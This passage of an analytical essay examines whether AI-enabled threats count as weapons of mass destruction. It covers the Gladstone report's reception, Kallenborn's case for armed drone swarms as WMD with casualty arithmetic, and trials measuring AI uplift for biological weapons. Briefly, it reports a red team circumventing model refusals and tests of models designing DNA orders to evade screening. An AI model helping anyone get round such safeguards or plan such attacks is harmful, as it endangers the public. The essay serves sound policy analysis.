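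Allen had some sympathy with the authors' worry about open weights, but asked whether developers would simply move to Europe. Others rejected the worry itself. The Decoder noted that a ban would have affected Meta, which was expected to release an open model at GPT-4's level. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, regarded open source as important for making AI safer. The reasoning is familiar from software, where more people looking at the code find more of its faults.

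Edouard Harris agreed with much of this. He told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the authors had spent a lot of time looking for ways to avoid such a measure. He told VentureBeat that open models help safety research, but that the risks come to outweigh the benefits as models become more powerful, because no one can tell how dangerous a released model might become in someone else's hands. The disagreement is mostly about how powerful a model must be for that to happen, which neither he nor LeCun had a way to measure in 2024.

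People already worried about AI liked the plan but were uneasy about its details. An early reader on LessWrong, an online forum where many of them write, praised it as concrete and polished. Mowshowitz agreed with most of the diagnosis and the direction of the remedies, and would have preferred the whole plan to doing nothing if other countries had joined. But he thought its drawbacks were too great, because low thresholds would push development abroad and make a treaty harder to reach. He also thought the plan failed to persuade informed sceptics, since it added little to arguments they had already heard and rejected. He thought a report with the government's name on it might help officials new to the subject feel free to take it seriously.

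Jeremie Harris blamed a change in the political climate. He told VentureBeat that before ChatGPT, policymakers took such warnings seriously but didn't know what to do about them. Afterwards, he said, the debate split between large companies that lobbied for light rules and campaigners who wanted a complete stop. He considered a complete stop unrealistic, though his own plan would have temporarily stopped the largest training runs.

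### What happened afterwards

TIME asked the State Department whether the bureau had decided to add AI to its list, and got no answer.

Beall had left Gladstone by the time the plan came out. That same day he launched a political action committee, Americans for AI Safety, to get AI safety legislation through Congress by the end of 2024, but Congress passed none. Gladstone also lobbied for its ideas. In June 2024 Gladstone AI (2024) published a guide for Congress that called for licences, liability and whistleblower protection. The guide went beyond the action plan's language by saying that developers should demonstrate "with high confidence" that a model is safe and secure before they begin to develop it. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 survey, where the same authors held that people can discover a model's dangerous abilities only by trial and error. If they were right, no developer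 could meet the standard, and the licence would amount to a ban.

In April 2025 the Harris brothers published another study, *America's Superintelligence Project*. They repeated their earlier warnings about theft and weak security, but now focused on how Washington might secure and safely run a project to build AI far beyond human ability.

The government moved away from the plan's main remedies. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recommended in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the government gather evidence and watch for dangers but not restrict open weights for the time being. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. That July his administration issued *Winning the Race* (2025), an action plan that encourages open models. An accompanying order told the Commerce Department to promote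 exports of complete American AI systems, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

Some of Gladstone's less controversial ideas resemble parts of the Trump plan. In *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, welcomed the plan's provisions for testing leading models for national security risks and for planning the response to AI incidents. It is impossible to tell whether Gladstone influenced these provisions, since many others had asked for the same things. Critics of the plan still compared AI with weapons. In its *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders*, the Institute for Security and Technology saw a tension between protecting American AI and promoting open weights, and expected that controlling future models would involve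 "risks akin to nuclear proliferation".

By the summer of 2026, much of what Gladstone proposed was under debate again. Khan (2026), writing for the same institute, described a White House executive order on advanced AI, a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and a proposal from OpenAI, all from the first week of June. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI asked for a federal framework against cyber and CBRN threats, loss of control, and AI that speeds up its own improvement, all of which it thought could lead to "catastrophic outcomes". The Federation of American Scientists recounted in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* that, over the same summer, leading scientists called for an international body to contain AI risks and a bipartisan bill raised the possibility that the government could shut down dangerous systems. None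 of these proposals revived the ceiling on training, which Allen had dismissed.

OpenAI's list includes nearly the same risks as Gladstone's, but OpenAI does not claim that they belong together as something like WMD. The Federation of American Scientists moved further from Gladstone's view in *Converging Risks*, which followed meetings on AI in biosecurity, cyber, nuclear risk and the military. It concluded that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor" and arises from the way capable tools interact with the institutions around them. An official who takes that view has little use for a weapons category, though one who has to decide which office should deal with the problem, as the Harris brothers found in 2021, may still want one.

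## Armed drone swarms as a weapon of mass destruction

In 2017 Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangers from technology, released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In it, swarms of tiny drones recognise people's faces, fly at their heads and detonate a small explosive charge. A fictional manufacturer boasts that $25 million worth of drones could wipe out half a city. Russell showed the film to diplomats at a UN meeting on conventional weapons, and by the end of 2018 it had more than 70 million views. He argued that autonomous weapons are a means of mass destruction simply because an attacker can launch any number of them.

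*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies, examined Russell's claim and made the earliest detailed argument that an AI weapon is a WMD. In it, the consultant Zachary Kallenborn concluded that drone swarms in general are not WMD, but that one kind is. Gladstone later listed drone swarms among its fears, with less argument for calling them WMD.

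### Which swarms count

Kallenborn defines a drone swarm as several unmanned vehicles or weapons that pursue a shared objective and adjust their behaviour by communicating with one another. The vehicles can fly, sail or drive. He calls a thousand drones on pre-programmed paths "drones en masse" rather than a swarm.

An armed, fully autonomous drone swarm carries weapons, moves by itself and chooses its own targets. South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret can choose targets, but it stays in the demilitarized zone, where almost anyone in range is likely to be hostile. Kallenborn writes that a similar turret in Antarctica would threaten nobody, but that it could reach a research station if it were on wheels.

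He thought armies would be tempted to build such swarms because no human crew could supervise tens of thousands of drones. But he thought they might also hold back, since a coding error could turn the swarm on their own troops or send it into a neutral country. He called it plausible that the weapon would emerge, which seems about right for 2020.

### Two criteria met and one failed

Kallenborn asked why governments treat WMD differently from other weapons and found three reasons: the amount of harm, the inability to spare civilians, and the unusual way the weapons injure people. He started from this question because he found existing definitions inadequate, both those that list weapon types and those based on effect. He also rejected the 1948 clause on future weapons of comparable effect, because assassins have used ricin to kill a single person, so a weapon "comparable" to a biological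 one could be a handgun.

He argued that a swarm can exceed any casualty threshold because its owner can always add drones or give them bigger bombs. The main obstacle is the software needed to coordinate them. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he pointed out that Intel flew 100 unarmed drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018.

Kallenborn argued that software could not reliably tell a farmer with a rake from a soldier with a rifle, especially through smoke or rain. Even a correctly identified soldier may be sick or wounded, and so not a lawful target. A swarm under human control can avoid this problem, so he excluded it from the WMD category.

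Kallenborn conceded that swarms don't fit the WMD category in how they injure people. They use bullets and explosives, whereas existing WMD use poison, disease or radiation. This difference matters more than he allowed, because those unusual effects are why governments need special masks, vaccines and detectors, and offices to manage them. Kallenborn himself wrote that such offices would have no reason to take on swarms.

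### Swarms in the jobs that WMD do

The study then compares swarms with existing WMD in four roles, based on the harm each weapon can do, the defences against it, its stealth and how long it stays dangerous.

| Role | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Drone swarms |
|---|---|---|
| Killing many people | Nuclear weapons kill reliably and at once. Chemical and biological weapons depend on the weather, and disease can take days to appear | Highly effective against civilians and infantry. Faster than disease and less dependent on weather than gas, but far easier to defend against |
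| Deterring another state | Only nuclear weapons are particularly good at this | Weaker, because an enemy who expects to stop the swarm will not fear it enough |
| Assassination | Tiny amounts of a chemical or biological agent can go unnoticed | Poor, because a swarm is loud and easy to see. A single drone would do better |
| Keeping an enemy out of an area | Chemical agents can linger for days or weeks, and fallout for years | Useful in some places, but limited by batteries and weather |

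Swarms have one strong role in the comparison, killing people who have no defences, but conventional bombers can do this too. Kallenborn rated swarms poorly on deterrence, which is what most sets nuclear weapons apart.

Kallenborn's *In Defense of 'WMD'* (2020) ranks armed drone swarms alongside chemical weapons, some biological weapons and possibly the smallest nuclear weapons. Kallenborn suggests 1,000 drones, each carrying as much explosive as a hand grenade, as a rough baseline for mass destruction, but admits that the figure is arbitrary.

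### The Nagasaki figure

Kallenborn's best-known number comes from an article he wrote for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 2021. To reach Nagasaki levels of harm, Kallenborn wrote, a swarm would need only 39,000 armed drones, or perhaps fewer if each could hurt several people. The calculation is simple:

deaths = number of drones × share that get through × deaths per drone that gets through

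He used 39,000 deaths, the lowest of the usual estimates for Nagasaki, and implicitly assumed that every drone gets through and kills exactly one person. Using 80,000 deaths, the top of the range in his 2020 study, would double the number of drones.

The weakest assumption is that no drones are lost. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian sources, small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video, are typically 20% to 50% effective. At those rates, still assuming one death per hit, it would take 78,000 to 195,000 drones to match the lower Nagasaki figure. But these drones attack soldiers with jammers and armour, which people in a city street don't have. A charge exploding in a crowd could also kill several people. If a third of the drones got through and each of those killed three people, 39,000 drones would again be enough.

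So the figure isn't absurd, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of five. Manufacturing is no longer the obstacle. Ukraine produced an estimated 4.5 million drones in 2025, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), or 39,000 in a little over three days. The attacker would still have to bring them all within range of one city and coordinate them, whereas a single aircraft carried the Nagasaki bomb.

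The same arithmetic better supports the comparison with chemical weapons. At Ukrainian success rates, Kallenborn's baseline swarm of 1,000 drones would kill 200 to 500 people if each hit killed one person. That is more than the Office of Technology Assessment's old estimate for a missile warhead full of sarin.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that any conventional weapon would count as a weapon of mass destruction if an army used enough of it. Nayan, describing the disagreement among scholars, remarks that a drone in itself may act like a conventional weapon, and it is unclear why 10,000 of them should be classed differently. Kallenborn replies that the drones in a swarm communicate and act together, so the swarm is one weapon, with far fewer limits on its size than a single bomb has. He proposed that states decide which swarms qualify by using a "swarm score" based on the number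 of armed drones and the power of their munitions, though he granted that a limit of 1,000 drones might lead someone to build a swarm of 999.

This answers only part of the objection. The same number of drones could kill as many people without communicating with each other, yet Kallenborn would not count them as WMD. His case must therefore rest mainly on the swarm's inability to spare civilians, but anti-personnel landmines can't spare them either, and armies lay mines in great numbers. Kallenborn would say that a mine stays where someone put it. That is a real difference, though governments have regulated mines without calling them WMD.

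He thought they had managed it badly. The United States, Russia and China are among the thirty-two states that have stayed out of the landmine treaty, but all three have joined the main treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to want the WMD label for swarms, but it is not evidence that the label fits. Each of those treaties also covers a specific type of weapon, so swarms would probably need their own treaty whatever people called them.

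Targeting may also improve. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually spare civilians better than soldiers do, because they can more readily hold fire, have better sensors and don't panic. Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, thought in 2012 that even a limited ability to tell civilians from combatants in narrow circumstances might take up to 50 years. Kallenborn found Arkin's case intriguing but too dependent on technology that did not exist. He added that even a small error rate would produce many mistakes in a large swarm. If 0.1% of 39,000 drones chose the wrong target, that would be 39 mistakes, and a drone that mistook a school bus for a tank might pass the error on to the rest.

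If Arkin is right, a software update could take a swarm out of the WMD category without making it less deadly. Inspectors would struggle to notice, since the autonomy is mostly in the code, as Kallenborn acknowledged. Kallenborn's criterion also fits *Slaughterbots* badly, because the film's drones are frightening for how accurately they identify people. He did worry that a regime might commit genocide with swarms that recognise ethnic features, but such a swarm would be dangerous because its targeting worked. A swarm that human operators deliberately sent against a city would fall outside his category.

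The dispute over defences started with the film. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI at the think tank CNAS (2017), called it "very much science fiction". The assumptions he rejected included that no effective defence exists and that governments can't keep military weapons from terrorists (list reprinted by Mind Matters, 2018). The film's makers answered that an arms race would shift power towards groups that treaties don't restrain. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction" (quoted in bitwrench's *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances*, 2018).

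Kallenborn acknowledged that many defences against drones exist. He cited an inventory of 537 counter-drone systems on the market, as well as machine guns, jammers, microwaves and nets. But nets don't stop ground vehicles, jamming works less well on drones that need no radio link, and a swarm can carry its own jammers. He also cited a 2012 model in which eight drones overwhelmed an American destroyer's defences and about four hit the ship, though better jamming would reduce the number of hits. His strongest response is that civilians have almost none of this equipment.

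Choussat (2026) takes that last point further, arguing that drones can threaten civilians indiscriminately well before they can pick out hardened targets on a battlefield. A reader of *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* objected that a terrorist who wants to kill a crowd would do better with a rifle or a truck. This objection seems right for small groups but is less reassuring about states, and Kallenborn himself expected only states with advanced armed forces to build sophisticated swarms in the near term.

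### What armies have used

The first state to send a drone swarm into battle was Israel, in May 2021, according to *A Plague on the Horizon* (Kallenborn, 2024). The swarm located Hamas fighters for other weapons to attack. In Ukraine, the swarms themselves are armed. Ukrainian units have used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Cipher Brief. The drones determine among themselves which will attack first and when, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*. They coordinate the order of attack but don't choose the targets, and eight drones are far fewer than 39,000.

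The drones used in the largest attacks have much less autonomy. Russia and Iran launch Shahed drones, which cost $20,000 to $50,000 each, in large waves along routes that crews load beforehand. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes this as a rudimentary swarm that relies on numbers, but it isn't a swarm by Kallenborn's definition. In June 2025 Ukraine reported hitting 41 aircraft at four Russian bases and destroying at least 13, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* President Zelensky said that each drone had its own operator, although the CSIS title calls them swarms.

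There is less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. A UN panel wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Kargu-2, "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, quote the panel but say only that autonomous weapons "may" have been used in combat. They also say Kallenborn makes a strong case that armed drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction.

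Armies have therefore demonstrated large numbers of drones, coordination and perhaps autonomous targeting, but apparently never all three together on a large scale. In 2024 Kallenborn called drone swarms "potential future weapons of mass destruction", but his handbook chapter *Swarming Drones* calls them new weapons of mass destruction.

### What diplomats call them

Kallenborn wanted the United States to formally declare that armed, fully autonomous swarms are WMD. This would have some legal effect, because the treaties on outer space and the seabed restrict where states may place WMD but do not define the term. He also said the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation would be likely to lead the work against these swarms. Two years later, the same bureau asked for what became the Gladstone report.

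No state appears to have accepted the label. The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), uses that name or "autonomous weapons systems" throughout and never mentions mass destruction. The Assembly expressed concern about an arms race and about such weapons reaching armed groups. But it sent the matter to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who had watched *Slaughterbots* eight years earlier, and asked them to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

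Those negotiations have not begun. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, and at their November 2026 review conference Russia rejected the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Members instead gave a group of experts until the end of 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it will be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to binding rules (JURIST, 2026, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*).

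Even supporters of a ban have reason to avoid the WMD label, because a WMD rule would apply only to swarms large enough to kill many people. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and on that view a single drone that hunts one person without such control would be unacceptable.

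## AI help with biological and chemical weapons

Unlike drone swarms, lethal chemical and biological weapons fit the WMD category without stretching it. They have been included since 1948, so the debate about them is over how much AI helps. Dario Amodei made an early forecast about this in his July 2023 Senate testimony, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), which Gladstone cited. He wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm depend on specialised knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. In six months of tests, Anthropic had found that AI systems could already fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably".

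He saw "a substantial risk" that within two to three years, if progress continued and nobody added suitable safeguards, AI would be able to supply all the missing pieces. That could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

The forecast period ended in July 2026. The forecast is hard to judge because it concerns what AI could do without safeguards, and the leading companies have since added them. Neither the absence of an attack nor an alarming test score settles whether it was right. A fair test would be to see whether an untrained person, using a model with its safeguards removed, could complete the steps that would otherwise have stopped them. Several groups have now run parts of that test.

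### The steps between wanting a weapon and using it

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) divides the work into five stages, which are ideation (choosing an agent and a plan), acquisition (getting hold of the agent), magnification (making enough of it), formulation (turning it into a usable form) and release. (An LLM is a large language model.) Someone making a chemical weapon goes through roughly the same stages.

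The attacker has to get through every stage without attracting the police. AI seems most useful for reading, planning and troubleshooting. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) stresses troubleshooting. A good enough model might help in real time when someone gets stuck in an unfamiliar procedure, which a website can't do.

AI can do much less about poor hands-on skills, missing equipment or suspicious suppliers. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, may screen what their customers ask for. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether its models could design orders that would both work and evade this screening. The models sometimes did one or the other, but never both.

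Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, also tried biological weapons and failed. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) attributes this failure to the cult's poor understanding of the bacterium it was using. Aum had money, time and members with scientific training, so its failure shows how hard the work is. People worry that a knowledgeable AI assistant might help a similar group overcome such a lack of understanding.

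### Novices with known agents, experts with new ones

AI might let more people make biological or chemical agents that experts already understand, or help experts make new ones. OpenAI calls the first "increased access" and the second "increased novelty". According to Futurism, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said in June 2025 that the company worried more about people copying known threats than about new ones.

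Anthropic has two thresholds for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic explained in September 2026 that a model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

The two dangers involve different people. Millions have a basic technical background, though very few of them want to commit mass murder. Experts are scarce, but a state weapons programme can already employ some. A new agent might be worse than any known one, since doctors would have no vaccine or treatment ready. But some known agents spread from person to person, so helping novices could also cause a very large disaster.

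Researchers can study novices in a randomised trial by using harmless materials in place of dangerous ones, but the invention of new pathogens is hard to study this way because few people are qualified and a success would itself be dangerous. Almost all the experiments below are therefore about access.

They are also almost all about biology. Anthropic started there because a virus, unlike a chemical, can spread far beyond its first target. This is sensible, but it leaves little public evidence on whether AI helps with chemical weapons, even though Anthropic's thresholds cover both. Panofsky's old complaint about lumping unlike weapons together also applies here.

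### Written plans, early 2024

For their study at RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest recruited 15 teams of three to play attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, in four scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eleven also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023.

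Experts in biology and security then scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The study combined the two scores like this:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that was strong in operations or biology but very weak in the other therefore got a low viability score. One team scored 4.5 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability score of 2.37.

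The main comparison covered twelve of the teams. Those with only the internet averaged 3.52 and those with AI averaged 3.30, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

The study compared four teams with eight, so it could have detected only a large effect. A rough calculation from the published scores gives a 95% range from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. These results are too imprecise to support the conclusion, which Walsh (2024) quotes from RAND, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor.

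The models also had their safeguards on. One of them refused many detailed questions, and a team using it went back to Google. The best plan came from an extra team skilled at getting round such refusals, but Mouton and colleagues found that this skill hadn't helped. The team had done well on the biology by reading scientific papers carefully. It also skipped the formal scoring discussion, which had lowered the other teams' marks by more than half a point on average. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had AI.

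OpenAI published its study six days later. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people at student level. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Each person did five written tasks, one for each stage, in a session of up to five hours. Outside specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. It called the result "at most a mild uplift". Only the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, so it is impossible to tell whether they gained more because they knew what to ask or because they had that version.

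OpenAI also noticed that participants could find written methods online more easily than it had expected, even for quite dangerous agents. This left less for GPT-4 to add, and it suggests that finding the written method was never the main obstacle.

### The trial behind Anthropic's stronger safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter controls on misuse and theft. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these controls. Anthropic added them partly because of another planning trial. Groups of eight to ten people, hired through outside firms, had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

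The internet group averaged 25% and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each give or take 13 points. People with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Anthropic reported these as uplifts of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. In an earlier round, the uplift from the previous model, Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53 times.

This is the clearest positive result in any of the planning studies, but the trial was small. At the extremes of the margins of error, the uplift from Opus 4 could be anywhere from about 1.3 to about 6 times. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error, though the company later wrote that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer.

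Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would be acceptable, and that five times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 came in just under the lower threshold. The company tightened its safeguards anyway, which seems right, because the result was too close for it to rule out the danger.

The upper limit makes less sense. Since the internet group scored 25%, even perfect plans from everyone with Claude would have shown an uplift of only four times. The trial could not have reached the level that Anthropic considered dangerous. (The alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was out of reach too, if it means the difference between the groups' scores.)

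Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the company's danger threshold of 0.80, and 0.72 on a second, in the uncertain range. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic as calling its decision "precautionary and provisional".

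Other companies published fewer studies of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, lists Anthropic's trial and "None" for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It presumably counted only tests of recent models, since OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study the year before.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

A written plan doesn't show whether someone can do the laboratory work. Anthropic had already run a small laboratory experiment in 2024, in which eight people followed basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no benefit from Claude, but all eight did surprisingly well. The group was too small to settle much, so Anthropic helped pay for a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

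That study appears to be *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block answers about dangerous biology.

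Participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus, using only harmless materials. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is no real difference. The researchers had planned for 40% with AI and 19% without, and a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups overestimated how often novices would succeed and how much AI would help them.

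Because so few people finished, the main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI raising it to 2.6 times the rate without AI. The detailed results lean towards some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

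They then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the main result, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered beforehand. It still seems the best available summary, and mid-2025 models probably gave modest help.

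The trial's main result is easier to trust because it went against the warnings of the AI companies, whose own forum helped to fund the trial.

### Why plans and laboratory work gave different answers

Using Claude Opus 4 more than doubled the score of a written plan, but a group with access to Opus 4 and competing models did no better at completing the laboratory work. These results are compatible because writing a plan and carrying out laboratory work are different tasks.

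Part of the explanation is how plans are graded. A grader can give a plan 63% for getting most things right, but a laboratory procedure with one fatal mistake produces nothing. In a hypothetical ten-step procedure, a person who gets each step right 90% of the time would complete all ten only about 35% of the time.

The internet group in the laboratory also had eight weeks to catch up, while Anthropic's participants had only two days. A quick, well-organised assistant is a great advantage when time is that short, but in eight weeks a person with a search engine can find much of what AI would have explained within hours.

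Novices may also not notice when a model is wrong, while an expert knows which answers to distrust. Test-makers usually write questions in technical language that novices may not use. Participants in the laboratory had only a four-hour course on using AI. Those who used AI more did no better on the cell-growing task, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because videos can show careful hand movements.

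A lack of hands-on skill doesn't seem to fully explain what stopped people. Growing cells depends heavily on hands-on skill, yet more than half of the participants managed it without any AI. They had more trouble assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models might stop making these mistakes of knowledge. Opus 4 had matched or beaten human scientists on a written test of similar work, so the test was a poor guide to what happened in the lab.

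For the same reason, the trial doesn't show how much later models would help. GPT-5 became available only on the 28th day, and participants did most of the work with models that are now several generations old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, since newer tools make fewer errors with DNA and people are getting better at using AI. But a more capable chatbot may be no better at teaching someone to keep a dish of cells free of contamination. Only another trial could show whether newer models help more, and it would take months, so the models it tested would also be old by the time it finished.

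The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of the work. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and its inventory included the right materials. An attacker would have to obtain both, combine the separate tasks into one project, and keep it secret.

### What the companies have found since

OpenAI said in June 2025 that it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology, as Fortune (2025) reported. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks online, as having reached that level. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2025 Google reported in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model had triggered an early warning for the company's threshold on help with CBRN weapons. Within about three months,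 all three companies had models that they could no longer confidently call safe without extra protection, though none had shown that its model was dangerous.

By 2026 Anthropic was more definite about known weapons. In June it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

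In September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and again treated the model as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the slightly older Mythos 5.1 in these tests, and it shared several of the weaknesses that had convinced Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 could not replace scarce experts.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about new weapons in November, for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic's case depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such evaluations are slow, which is a problem when a company releases a new model every month or two. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from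 May.

The companies made these judgements about their own products. They have some reason to overstate the danger, since a dangerous model sounds powerful, and a stronger reason to understate it, since a high rating makes a model harder to sell. Anthropic handles this conflict by selling the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

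There is now some evidence about real users too. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. The company blocked them, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* also reported. Much ordinary research on diseases would fit that description, and the cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon. But the users were scientists, whereas nearly all the trials had tested whether AI helps novices.

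Amodei's forecast was fairly accurate. Less than three years after his testimony, his company concluded that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. But he had spoken of AI filling in "all the missing pieces", and no published experiment shows that it can. The best laboratory evidence dates from the start of his forecast period and suggests that several pieces were still missing then.

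Whether his condition about safeguards is met now depends on which model a person uses. The leading companies have added filters, but these don't cover open models, which are only months behind. Models at least as capable as those in the 2025 trial are therefore probably available without any safeguards.

### Few attackers, or few capable ones

Sceptics can accept these test results and still doubt that they matter much. Their best-known argument is about tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Meta's Yann LeCun stressed the difficulty of the laboratory work in a November 2023 post that DailyAI reproduced. On this view, chatbots provide information, but the main obstacle is laboratory skill. The 2025 trial results support him, since about 19 in 20 novices failed even with a good laboratory.

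*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey (2025), argues that people overrate this obstacle and that safety tests relying on it give false comfort. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a large bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes do difficult practical work. But building a bomb is different from making a virus, and nobody has counted the amateurs who tried and gave up.

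Materials are another obstacle, though a shrinking one. Anthropic points to cheaper DNA synthesis and ready-made laboratory kits. Mouton and colleagues cite an estimate that a university laboratory could recreate a dangerous virus for as little as $100,000 in extra cost, while a vaccine might cost more than $1 billion. The $100,000 does not include the building, equipment and trained staff, which a university already has.

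There are also few people who want to carry out such attacks. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years. (They give this as 0.0001%, but it is about 0.017%.) The 36 attacks killed nine people in total, an average of 0.25 each. A sceptic can reasonably say that terrorists prefer guns and bombs, which work, and that access to a chatbot won't change that preference.

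This record has two possible explanations. Perhaps almost nobody wants a biological weapon, in which case AI changes little. Or perhaps some groups want one but don't try because it is so hard, in which case making it easier would lead to more attempts. Aum did want one, and some states may too. Anthropic cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. These states would have both the will and the staff.

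### An example of expected harm

People who worry about biological weapons usually grant that an attack is unlikely. Anthropic itself places the subject among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and says that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk. Their argument is that even a small rise in the chance of a very large harm is worth preventing. In its simplest form it is a multiplication:

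expected deaths a year = attempts a year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths if it succeeds

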